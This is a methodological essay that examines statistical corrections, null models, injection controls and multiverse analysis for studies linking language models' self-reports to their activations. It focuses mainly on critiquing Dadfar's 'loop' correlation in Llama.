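Dadfar applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to nine correlations and reported that all remained significant. Applying the correction to the printed p-values gives the same result. In the table, a result survives correction if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

| Rank | Correlation | p | Limit | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Qwen: mirror, expand, resonance | Below 0.0001 | 0.006 to 0.017 | Below 0.001 |
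| 4 | Llama: surge, steered runs | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 5 | Llama: surge, change within pairs | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| 6–8 | Llama: loop and surge, unsteered runs; shimmer, change within pairs | 0.002 | 0.033 to 0.044 | 0.002 |
| 9 | Llama: shimmer, steered runs | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

But Benjamini-Hochberg could not have removed any of these results. The limit for the largest p-value in a list is always 0.05, so if every p-value is below 0.05, they all pass. A researcher could run 1,000 tests on random numbers, list only the 50 or so with p < 0.05, apply the correction to that list and keep every one. The correction protects against false positives only if the list also includes the tests with p ≥ 0.05.

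Dadfar describes the nine tests as "pre-specified". If they were, nine is the correct family size, and the results are strong, since all nine would also pass the stricter Bonferroni limit of 0.0056. But the paper reports at least two other tests, "pulse" with low-frequency power in Llama and "resonance" with mid-frequency power in Qwen. Both lost significance after normalisation. Dadfar calls them candidates and discusses them openly, but leaves them out of the nine.

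Adding these two tests, with their final p-values of 0.052 and 0.79, expands the family to 11 and raises the largest adjusted p-value among the original nine only from 0.005 to 0.006. The omission matters more as a sign of how Dadfar drew up the list. If a candidate pair could be dropped after failing, other pairs might have been dropped without being mentioned.

The nine tests also cover only six combinations of word and summary. "Surge" appears three times, although Dadfar concluded that its correlation is not specific to introspection. "Shimmer" appears twice, and both tests use the same 70 steered runs.

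Counting a strong result twice can make a weaker one pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.029, 0.4 and 0.6. The second fails because its limit is 0.025. If the researcher counts the first result twice, the family has five tests, 0.029 moves to third place, and its limit rises to 0.030, so it passes. Dadfar's p-values are too small for this to have mattered, but it could easily matter in a study with weaker results.

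### Counting the whole grid

A sceptic would count every pair that Dadfar could have reported. The family for Llama's unsteered runs then has 30 tests and a Bonferroni limit of 0.00167. Dadfar's printed p-value for "loop", 0.002, appears to fail, but it is rounded. The exact value comes from

t = r√(N − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.44 and N = 50, t is 3.39 and p is 0.0014, which would round to 0.001. The printed r and p can both be right only if the unrounded r is about 0.435 to 0.437, which puts p between 0.0015 and 0.0016. So "loop" narrowly passes. The same calculation applies to "surge", which has the same printed r and p.

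The family of tests could be larger still. Three word groups and six summaries add 18 tests for Qwen, and the steered runs and the changes within pairs add 30 each for Llama, which brings the total to 108. The table shows whether "loop" remains significant after correction in each family. The last column uses the rank correlation for "loop", which has a p-value of 0.009, and assumes that the pairs Dadfar did not report had no small p-values.

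| Family | Tests | Bonferroni limit | Loop, Bonferroni | Loop, Benjamini-Hochberg | Loop by rank, Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadfar's list | 9 | 0.0056 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Llama, unsteered runs | 30 | 0.0017 | Just passes | Passes | Fails |
| The same, plus Qwen | 48 | 0.0010 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The same, plus Llama's steered runs and changes within pairs | 108 | 0.0005 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

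With Pearson's r, "loop" stays significant under Benjamini-Hochberg in every family. In the family of 30, it passes because "surge" has an equally small p-value, which raises the limit for both to 0.0033. Adding Qwen's 18 tests raises the limit to 0.0052 because three of Qwen's correlations are very strong. But Qwen's result for "mirror" is not evidence about Llama's result for "loop". Correcting each model separately avoids this problem and fits the question better.

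For "loop", the choice of correlation matters at least as much as the choice of family. Its rank correlation fails Bonferroni even with nine tests. In the family of 30, it would pass Benjamini-Hochberg only if at least six of the rank correlations had p-values of 0.01 or less, but Dadfar reports only one that low, the one for "loop". The correlation without outliers (p = 0.007) also fails in the family of 30. Even Pearson's r for "loop" fails Benjamini-Yekutieli in that family, unless some unreported pairs had very small p-values.

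Qwen's "mirror" would remain significant even if Dadfar had searched all 64 of Qwen's layers with all 18 pairs. The Bonferroni threshold for those 1,152 tests would be 0.00004, and the p-value for the rank correlation of "mirror" is about 0.00002, so no plausible amount of searching explains the result. Llama's "loop", the paper's leading example, is borderline and can lose significance under a different, reasonable choice of statistic.

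### Shuffling a whole sweep at once

Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If a researcher correlates loop words in self-reports with a summary of the activations at each of 80 layers, and neighbouring layers hold similar information, the correction still adjusts for 80 separate chances of a false positive.

A permutation test on the maximum statistic accounts for the overlap. The researcher calculates the correlation at every layer and records the largest absolute value. The researcher then shuffles the word counts among the runs, keeping each run's 80 summaries together, and records the largest absolute correlation again. After several thousand shuffles, the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which this value was at least as large as in the real data. Because each run's summaries stay together, shuffling preserves the resemblance between layers.

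Suppose the 80 layers overlap so much that they amount to ten independent tests. With 50 runs, the largest correlation would then have to reach about 0.39 to be significant under this method, compared with 0.47 under Bonferroni, so a correlation of 0.44 would be significant only under this method.

The method also works for Dadfar's grid. A researcher would keep each run's five word counts together and its six summaries together, shuffle which counts are paired with which summaries, and record the largest of the 30 correlations after each shuffle. This would replace the rough limits in the table above with one that fits the data, and it needs only the counts and summaries from Dadfar's existing 50 runs.

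### A sweep corrected well

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this method to find where a language model uses information about a person's demographic group. Robbani gave Mistral-7B a survey question and a description of the respondent, such as their race and political ideology. At one layer, he or she replaced part of the activations with those from a description of someone in a different group, and measured whether the model's predicted answers moved towards the second group's real answers. Robbani repeated this at all 32 layers for six combinations of attributes, with 12 pairs of groups per combination and 20 questions per pair.

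If a layer has no special effect, its shifts relative to a randomly chosen layer should be equally likely to be positive or negative. Robbani therefore reversed the signs of the shifts at random, applying the same reversal at all 32 layers, and recorded the largest test statistic each time. When Robbani treated all 240 combinations of pair and question as independent, four of the six attribute combinations had a significant layer. The strongest result was for race with political ideology (p = 0.0005).

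But 20 questions about the same pair of groups are not independent. When Robbani reversed the signs for whole pairs instead, trying all 4,096 combinations of 12 signs, the p-value of the strongest result rose to 0.066, and none of the six results was significant. Correcting for 32 layers would not have helped if the test had treated 12 pairs as 240 independent observations.

Layer 11 gave the strongest result for race with political ideology, and Robbani already had a reason to test it. An earlier analysis had found that one component of that layer represented demographic groups in a way that matched how they differ in real surveys. If the researcher chose the layer in advance, its test statistic of 3.22 gives p = 0.0020, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0042 for the 12 tests at layers named beforehand. The same statistic gives p = 0.066 if the researcher picked the layer as the best of 32.

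Robbani also tested layer 1, after noticing it during a first sweep of three attribute combinations. The paper marks the layer 1 results for those three combinations, including one with p = 0.016, as affected by selection, and treats only the other three as fresh tests. This disclosure takes up a sentence and a line in a table, and it lets readers decide which p-values to trust.

Correcting a p-value does not make the estimate smaller. Robbani also searched 1,024 attention heads, components within the layers, for the one whose activations best matched the survey differences between groups. For race with religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45, which was significant after correction for the search. When Robbani chose the head using some of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, it was only 0.21 to 0.32.

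### Do analyses that nobody ran count?

Everything so far assumes that someone can list the tests. Gelman and Loken's argument about forking paths implies that the list should include tests the researcher never ran but would have run on different data. They discuss a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, and point out that a difference only in red, or only in pink, would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but think the hypothesis allowed several statistical tests.

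Dadfar's comparison of Llama and Qwen has the same structure, because more than one pair in Qwen could have counted as a replication.

Gelman's blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) treats choices made before the analysis as no different from choices about which comparison to run. A family of 30 pairs is therefore too small if the word lists or the outlier rule would have changed had the data come out differently. Nobody can say how much larger the family should be, so no correction can account for these choices exactly.

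Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that the number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher tests whether any of 20 colours of jelly bean is linked to acne and finds p = 0.023 for green. The claim that at least one colour is linked to acne rests on all 20 tests, so each needs a significance threshold of 0.0025 (0.05/20). A claim about green jelly beans alone rests on one test, and Rubin thinks 0.05 is the right threshold for it, even if the researcher never mentions the other colours.

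Rubin applies similar reasoning to forking paths. If a researcher adjusts for a variable only because it correlated with the outcome in the sample, there are two possible tests, and the limit should be 0.025. The researcher can instead make a conditional inference, which refers only to imagined repetitions of the study that always adjust for that variable. Rubin argues that the other path is then irrelevant and the ordinary limit applies. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) extends the argument to most questionable research practices and attributes failed replications partly to mistakes in theory and interpretation that p-values do not measure.

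The distinction between claims is useful, and it counts against Dadfar's broader conclusion. "Llama's loop words track autocorrelation" is a claim about one pair, but any of the pairs could have supported the claim that "self-reports can reliably track internal states", so by Rubin's rule the broader claim needs a correction for all of them.

Rubin's argument for narrow claims is less convincing when the result determines which claim the researcher makes. Suppose 1,000 studies like Dadfar's each run 30 independent tests and report only the strongest pair, and no word is related to any summary. About 790 of the studies would report a correlation with p < 0.05, all of them false positives. Each pair would still have a 5% error rate across all 1,000 studies, but readers would see a pair mainly when its correlation was a false positive.

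### Conditioning on the choice

Selective inference keeps Rubin's idea of conditioning on the path taken, but changes the p-value to match. Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, describe an analyst who looks at some feature Q of the data, sees the value q, and then chooses a test statistic S, which comes out as s. The ordinary p-value compares s with all the data that could arise under the null hypothesis. The selective p-value compares it only with data that would have shown the analyst the same thing:

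p = P(S ≥ s, given that Q = q)

Rubin's conditional inference holds the test fixed but still compares the result with all possible data. That would be fair if the test had been determined by something unrelated to the result, such as which of two instruments was available. But Bi and colleagues point out that an analyst who looks at the data before choosing the test has already used part of the evidence.

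In the simplest case, a researcher reports a correlation only if p is below 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so the selective p-value is the ordinary one divided by 0.05. For "loop", this gives about 0.03 with Pearson's r, which is still significant. If the researcher had filtered by rank correlation instead, it would be 0.009/0.05, or 0.18, which is not significant. Benjamini-Hochberg led to the same conclusions in the family of 30, but this calculation does not require knowing how many other pairs the researcher tried.

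This also offers an answer to Gelman and Loken. The selective p-value already accounts for what the analyst saw, so nobody has to guess what the analyst would have done with different data. Bi and colleagues add that even the standard remedy, exploring one dataset and testing the resulting hypothesis on a new one, takes that hypothesis as given. It ignores which hypothesis the researcher would have tested if the first dataset had been different.

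Conditioning reduces power, and the loss grows with how much the analyst looked at. Suppose a researcher tests several independent pairs, picks the strongest, and conditions on the exact results for the others. The selective p-value is then the smallest p-value divided by the second smallest. If these are 0.001 and 0.05, the selective p-value is 0.02, but if they are 0.001 and 0.002, it rises to 0.5 even though the smallest p-value is the same.

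Bi and colleagues illustrate the method with data on drug resistance in 633 HIV samples. They imagine two analysts who search the data differently and arrive at different lists of important mutations. Both analysts can report valid p-values if each conditions on their own search, and the one who searched less will usually have more power. If the analysts collect new data, they can combine it with the information their searches left unused, which can give considerably more power than testing the new data alone.

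The method depends on a complete and honest record of what the analyst looked at. Dadfar's paper does not provide one. It gives two accounts of when the word lists were developed and does not explain how the nine tests were chosen as the family. Dividing by 0.05 is correct only if results were selected solely by a significance filter. If Dadfar also adjusted the word groups after seeing some of the correlations, the proper condition is more complicated, and nobody could write it down without knowing which ones Dadfar had seen.

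## Errors that correction leaves in place

Multiple-comparison correction limits how often chance alone produces a significant correlation. A significant result then means only that the true correlation is probably not zero. In a language model, many factors unrelated to self-monitoring could make it nonzero, such as differences in the length, topic or repetitiveness of the texts. Collecting more data doesn't remove these correlations and makes them more likely to reach significance. If one of these factors produces a true correlation of 0.1, a study with 50 runs will usually miss it, but with 2,000 runs the p-value will typically be about 0.00001, small enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests.

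### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test of BERT, an early language model, with its learned weights replaced by random numbers.

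The randomised BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The analysis averaged the activations over each sentence and found their principal components (main directions of variation) at each layer. Some components correlated weakly with the sentiment labels at p < 0.05, but none of these correlations is significant after correcting for the number of layers and components.

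A probe trained on the same activations also classified new sentences better than guessing. Correction does not remove this result, because the result is not due to chance. Even with random weights, the activations depend on the words in a review, so "awful" and "wonderful" lead to different activations, and a probe can learn which pattern goes with which label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had already noted that probes do surprisingly well on random networks. The probe's accuracy shows that sentiment can be recovered from the activations, but it does not show that BERT computed the sentiment.

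*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. The examples in the last column come from the self-report studies.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | Reporting the best of 80 layers |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly | Probe scores that explain 1% of the variance in ratings |
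| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Self-monitoring, repetition or the list format could explain the "loop" correlation |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about | Treating autocorrelation of norms as looping |

Correction deals with only part of the first failure. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Switching off either component alone leaves the output unchanged. The explanations that only A determines the output and that only B does therefore fit equally well, however many inputs the researcher tries. To rule out the explanation that only B matters, the researcher has to set A to 1 while the input is 0 and see the output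 change. Similarly, more runs with Dadfar's prompt would measure the "loop" correlation more precisely without showing what causes it.

### Randomised networks as a null model

The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

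Comparing BERT with 100 randomised copies changed several probing results. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT but did not significantly beat probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but training did not detectably make it easier for a probe to read there.

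In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The copies kept the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) but had randomised later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. In the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised copies. Training the later layers had therefore improved the predictions, but much of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

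The choice of null model is a researcher degree of freedom, and some null models are too easy to beat. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics. Every physical quantity they tried beat a null model made by shuffling its values across points in space and time, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any such network's activations share. Untrained networks and networks trained on other equations were a harder comparison. A probe recovered one term of a network's own equation with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08.

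A randomised network can also be too unlike the original to serve as a useful comparison. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of protein models, the random networks never produced an attention weight above the threshold for inclusion, so they could not be compared with the originals.

A statistical test that compares too few copies of a network can easily miss a real difference. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared how well models' activations matched recordings of human brains. On one benchmark, models trained on stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks and 0.053 higher than models trained on code. Only the smaller difference remained statistically significant after Holm's correction, probably because the study used very few random networks and their scores varied.

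Dadfar did not compare Llama with a randomised network. A randomised Llama writes gibberish and cannot produce a self-report, but researchers could instead feed the 50 texts that the real Llama wrote through randomised copies and recalculate the autocorrelation at layer 5. If "loop" words correlated with it at about 0.44 in the copies too, the text alone could explain the result. The copies would need activations of realistic size, because Dadfar's summaries depend on norms. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes rearranging the weights within each layer, which destroys what the network does but largely preserves the average size of its activations.

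### Planting a state and asking about it

A randomised network can show whether a correlation depends on training, but not whether the model's report depends on the measured state. To test the latter, researchers can plant a known state and see whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added directions for particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The models sometimes detected one and named the concept.

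In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) applied stricter controls to a direction for pain from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). The direction was derived from the difference between activations on descriptions of pain and on matched descriptions of other states, such as fear and sadness. Ferrara added it to a model's activations at every token while the model read one of 120 neutral tasks and wrote an answer. He then asked the model in a new message whether anything had changed, with five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

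The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a version of that Qwen model with extra training to stop it from denying feelings. Ferrara injected pain, sadness and fear at four strengths and worded the question in three ways, which makes 108 conditions with 120 trials each. Three controls accompanied them:

- **Sham runs**, with no injection. A model that always claims to be in pain would do so here too.
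- **Random directions**, scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. Matching only the length of the directions would be too lenient, because a random direction of the same length usually disrupts the model less. Dadfar also tried five random directions when steering the smaller Llama, but does not describe matching them for disruption.
- **Text only**, where the model saw the same transcript, including its altered answer, but processed it without any injection.

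In 106 of the 108 conditions, whenever the model named the emotion correctly with the state present, it also did so from the text alone. The other two conditions had one exception each. With 120 trials per condition, a true exception rate of 2.5% would produce no exceptions only about 5% of the time, so 2.5% is a reasonable upper limit on the rate in each of the 106.

The injected state was still present when the model answered. At the last token before the report, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the model had processed only the text. Ferrara also trained the models to report the injected state, using transcripts with the same wording in every condition. The trained models named the state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks, so the experiment could have detected an accurate report.

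### How the question and the baseline affect the result

Ferrara also tested the larger Qwen 2.5 32B without extra training. In all 17,640 reports, including those from sham runs, the model answered that nothing had changed. Identical answers cannot track the injected state, but the model might still carry a signal that they don't show. Ferrara therefore tried other kinds of question on the smaller models, including one that measured how the injected state changed the probability of each of 11 options. At the highest strength, injecting joy, calm, the ocean or music raised the probability of the matching option the most in 15% to 55% of tasks with Qwen, compared with 9% expected by chance. Pain and sadness did not pass this test at any strength.

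An earlier study by the same author, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), shows that the choice of self-report measure can determine whether a researcher finds a signal. Ferrara asked eight models whether someone had altered their computation, and scored them by the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial would get a higher detection score than a sham trial, which is 0.5 for guessing. The overall score was 0.5007. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers carried no signal, but its stated confidence scored 0.647 because it was less confident after an intervention.

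Ferrara used equivalence testing to calculate how large the effect could be, rather than treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The test put the overall score less than 0.0015 above 0.5. Dadfar's descriptive control was too small to give a useful limit. But Ferrara's limit applies only to the scored answers. Constant answers score exactly 0.5 with no scatter, which makes the limit look tight even if another measure would detect an effect.

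The text-only baseline in the pain study was also weak. At the highest strength, models that saw only the text named pain in 5 of 1,800 reports about themselves. When an uninjected model read the same altered answers as someone else's writing, it recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. Asking an outside reader is therefore a better way to find out what a text reveals than asking the model about itself.

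In the main runs, Ferrara switched off the injection before asking the question. Leaving it on made little difference at about the strength used in *The Pain Axis*, where the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage that Ferrara presented as someone else's. The injection was affecting what Llama wrote about emotions in general, so the 37.8% doesn't count as a success. Steering could have had the same effect on the ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study.

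Results were better for sadness and fear. In six of 20 comparisons, the models named the injected emotion more often in themselves than in the passage. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements about the passage. In two of the 20, the models named the emotion more often in the passage.

### What a probe reads and what a report uses

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it can use any difference in activations between the conditions. The model's report depends on how its later layers process the same activations, and those layers may not use that difference. A probe accuracy of 98% is therefore weak evidence that the model can report the state.

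A correlation between a model's self-report and a probe's reading does not show that the report depends on the probed direction, because the text of the conversation can affect both. A cheerful conversation, for example, could raise both the model's happiness rating and the happiness probe's reading, even if the model does not use the probed direction when it chooses a rating.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in experiments where models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words did as well or better, so success that had looked like introspection did not require it. In one test with three possible labels, a classifier reached 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. When Singh and colleagues derived labels from an arbitrary direction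 unrelated to the text's meaning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

A model's reports of its temperature setting have the same weakness. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request usually reported a high temperature, regardless of the real setting. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature as accurately as the first did.

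Correlational studies could also use an outside reader. In the rating study, a second model could read each conversation and predict the first model's happiness rating. If the prediction correlated with the probe as strongly as the real rating did, there would be no evidence that the rating contained private information. If the real rating still predicted the probe score after adjusting for the reader's prediction, the case for self-monitoring would be stronger, though a better reader's predictions might account for the remaining correlation.

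### Which control answers which explanation

Yes-or-no questions about injected thoughts need their own controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It also asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. A general shift towards answering "yes" explained the entire increase in reported detections. Singh and colleagues instead put the concept in the prompt, telling models that they were obsessed with it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported this as an injection. They may have been responding to something unusual without detecting any change to their activations.

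| Rival explanation | Control with an injected state | Control in a correlational study |
|---|---|---|
| Any network would give this result | Inject into randomised copies, if they can still answer | Feed the same texts through randomised copies |
| The model tends to say yes | Sham runs and unrelated questions | None needed, as a constant answer cannot correlate |
| Any disturbance would do | Random directions matched for disruption | Replace the probe with random directions |
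| The text gives the answer away | Text-only condition and an outside reader | An outside reader |
| The state colours every answer | Ask about someone else's text | Ask the model to rate the user |
| The state fades before the question | A probe just before the report | The same |
| The report format is insensitive | A model trained to report the state | The same |
| Longer texts raise both measures | Compare the same transcript with and without the state | Adjust for the number of tokens |

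### Injected states and natural ones

In an ordinary conversation, the text causes the model's state, so it is hard to tell whether a report comes from the text or the state. Injection changes the state without changing the text, but the resulting state has no ordinary cause. Ferrara added the same vector at every token, and nothing in the neutral tasks gave the model a reason to be in pain. A model might fail to report this state and still report one that arose naturally, along with the activations that normally accompany it. Ferrara's negative result therefore does not show that Dadfar's "loop" correlation is spurious.

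A correct report of an injected state would also be ambiguous, because the injected vector might directly make the word "pain" more likely without the model registering that it is in any particular state. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* uses the term "causal bypassing" for reports that look accurate but arise without going through the state itself.

The label on the injected state may also be wrong. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with the pain direction injected, it never used words for physical pain. At about the strength used in *The Pain Axis*, nine of its ten completions included words such as "guilty" or "worthless". "Sadness" might have been a better answer than "pain", although Ferrara's scoring would have counted it as wrong. The many reports that nothing had changed would still be wrong under a different label.

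Ferrara trained Llama and Qwen to report six injected directions and tested them on five others. When asked the question used in training, the models named the new directions in at most 6% of trials and often gave the label of a similar direction, such as "pain" for sadness. Their success after training therefore does not show that they already had a general ability to report injected directions and only needed the right question.

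Studying natural states avoids these problems but brings back the difficulty of separating the state from the text. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examined models that could not produce an answer they might partly know, like a person with a word on the tip of their tongue. Signals from the models' activations and answer probabilities predicted these failures better than chance. The number of tip-of-the-tongue reports depended mostly on the model's family, ranging from 4 for one model to 1,468 for another. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted failure better than any probe. A probe for "I am about to fail" may therefore largely measure how hard the question is, which an outsider can also estimate. To separate the model's state from the question's difficulty, researchers could focus on questions that one model fails and similar models answer.

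## How to build a multiverse for a self-report correlation

Controls can test what causes a correlation, but a researcher also needs to know whether it depends on one particular word list, layer or statistic. A multiverse analysis tests this by running every defensible specification instead of one. For Llama's "loop" correlation, a modest set of options gives more than 3,000 specifications, and Dadfar published results for three of them.

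### Multiverse analysis

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed two studies by Durante and colleagues, who had reported that single women were less religious at fertile times of the month, while women in relationships were more religious. Durante and colleagues had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of a woman's next period, who counted as single, and whom to exclude. Where they could, Steegen et al. took alternatives to these choices from the same team's other papers, so the team would have little reason to call them unreasonable.

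The options for the first study gave 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that used a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but a computed length to estimate her next period. The published result had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the remaining 120 specifications gave p < 0.05. In the second study, the published p-value was 0.004, and 88 of 210 specifications were significant.

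The results also showed which choices mattered. One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. In the second study, the effect mostly disappeared when women who gave this answer were counted as being in relationships. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the multiverse from 210 specifications to 70. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and note that a more precise theory can also deflate it. For example, if researchers had a theory of what "loop" describes in a model's processing, they would know which activation summary to use.

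### The specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote "False-Positive Psychology", developed a similar method in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). It has three steps. Researchers first list the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant. They then plot the results in order of size, with the choices behind each result shown below it. Finally, they test all the results jointly. Steegen et al. had varied only how the data were processed, while a specification curve can also include different statistical models.

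Their working paper, *Specification Curve* (2015), applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each proposing a specification in which the effect went away. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, varying the storms excluded, the measure of femininity and the variables adjusted for. The estimate had the predicted sign in 1,704 of them but was significant in only 37. Both the original team and its critics could therefore have found reasonable specifications to support their positions, though the critics had far more to choose from.

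### A design for "loop" and autocorrelation

The table sets out one possible multiverse for Dadfar's main finding.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Word list (4) | Dadfar's five words; the same without "iteration"; the same plus "recursion", "cycle" and "repeat"; "loop" alone |
| Way of counting (3) | Total; rate per 1,000 tokens; whether any listed word appears |
| Layer (5) | 4, 5, 6, 20 or 40 |
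| Activation summary (3) | Autocorrelation of the norms over the whole run; the same within short windows, then averaged; average cosine similarity of successive activations |
| Text length (3) | No adjustment; partial correlation; only the last 3,000 tokens of each run |
| Correlation (2) | Pearson; rank |
| Exclusions (3) | None; outliers; runs stuck in repetition |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 3,240 specifications.

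Each option needs a reason. Leaving out "iteration" makes sense because the word may refer only to the next item in the list. Including layers 4 and 6 tests whether layer 5 is special. Using the last 3,000 tokens is reasonable because Dadfar considers late text more revealing and the shortest runs are about that long. Other options need a check first. For example, a researcher should drop the rate per 1,000 tokens if the number of loop words does not grow in proportion to length.

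The next step is to remove combinations that are redundant or make no sense. Here, the problems come from pairing certain ways of counting with certain treatments of length.

| | No adjustment | Partial correlation | Last 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Rate | Keep | Remove (adjusts for length twice) | Remove (same result as the total) |
| Any listed word | Keep | Keep | Keep |

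If every text has 3,000 tokens, the rate is the total divided by a constant, so both give the same correlation. Combining the rate with a partial correlation adjusts for length twice. Removing these two cells, which contain 360 specifications each, leaves 2,520. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) similarly avoided duplicates by varying one setting only under the methods that used it.

Some of the remaining specifications may fail to produce a result. For example, the correlation can't be calculated if no run contains "loop" in its last 3,000 tokens. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that researchers should report such failures, because they may occur mostly with particular options. In one of their reanalyses, the calculation failed with only one of the two types of regression they tried.

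### Which specifications the saved data allow

Only some of the 2,520 specifications can be run with the data that Dadfar saved, even if the full texts of the 50 runs are available. Three of the four word lists require a new count of the words in those texts.

| Data available besides the texts | Possible specifications |
|---|---|
| Activations at all five layers | 2,520 |
| Activations at layer 5 only | 504 |
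| Only the norm at each token of layer 5 | 336 |
| Only the finished autocorrelation for each run | 120 |

Dadfar's public archive is too small to hold the layer 5 activations, so cosine similarity cannot be calculated from it. The norms would be enough to recalculate the autocorrelation within windows or for the last 3,000 tokens. Dadfar describes the archive as containing data from the 50 runs but does not specify whether the data include the norms or the full texts.

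Linde and colleagues faced the same limit when they reanalysed a study of friendships among schoolchildren. The raw survey answers were not public, so the team could vary only the later steps of the analysis. Researchers studying a language model can avoid this limit if they have the full texts. They can feed the texts back through the same version of Llama and record the activations at every layer, without generating any new runs.

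### Separate curves for separate questions

A multiverse can mislead if it mixes interchangeable choices with choices that change the question. Linde and colleagues use a framework by Del Giudice and Gangestad to tell them apart. Options belong in the same multiverse if there is no reason to prefer one of them. If one option is clearly better, or the options measure different things, researchers should analyse them separately or drop the worse one. They should also analyse options separately when they do not know which is better.

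The exclusion rules and most of the word lists are probably interchangeable, but the treatments of length are not. An unadjusted correlation measures whether runs with more loop words have higher autocorrelation, while an adjusted one measures whether they still do after accounting for length. Because 1,800 of the 2,520 specifications adjust for length and only 720 don't, a median across all of them would mostly reflect the adjusted results. Dadfar thinks that adjusting for length removes part of the effect, while a sceptic would distrust any result without an adjustment. Plotting one curve for the adjusted specifications and another for the unadjusted ones would let each of them look at the relevant results.

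The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Dadfar's claim concerns layer 5, but four-fifths of the specifications use other layers. If the correlation existed only at layer 5, the median would be close to zero, and the multiverse would seem to refute a true claim. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to software for the method, quotes Del Giudice and Gangestad's warning about "drowning reasonable effect estimates in a sea of unjustified alternatives". The software's developers long hesitated to add the joint test for this reason.

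Including too many similar options causes the opposite error, making a result look more robust than it is. Linde and colleagues imagine calculating the average of a billion observations a million times, leaving out a different typical observation each time. All million results would agree, but their agreement would not be evidence of robustness. In the "loop" design, a researcher could make the same error by adding dozens of word lists that differ only in words the model almost never uses.

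A multiverse for Martorell and Bianchi's study could combine different ways of reading the rating digit with several neighbouring layers. It should not combine probe scores from before and after the question, because they measure different things.

### The variants that Dadfar published

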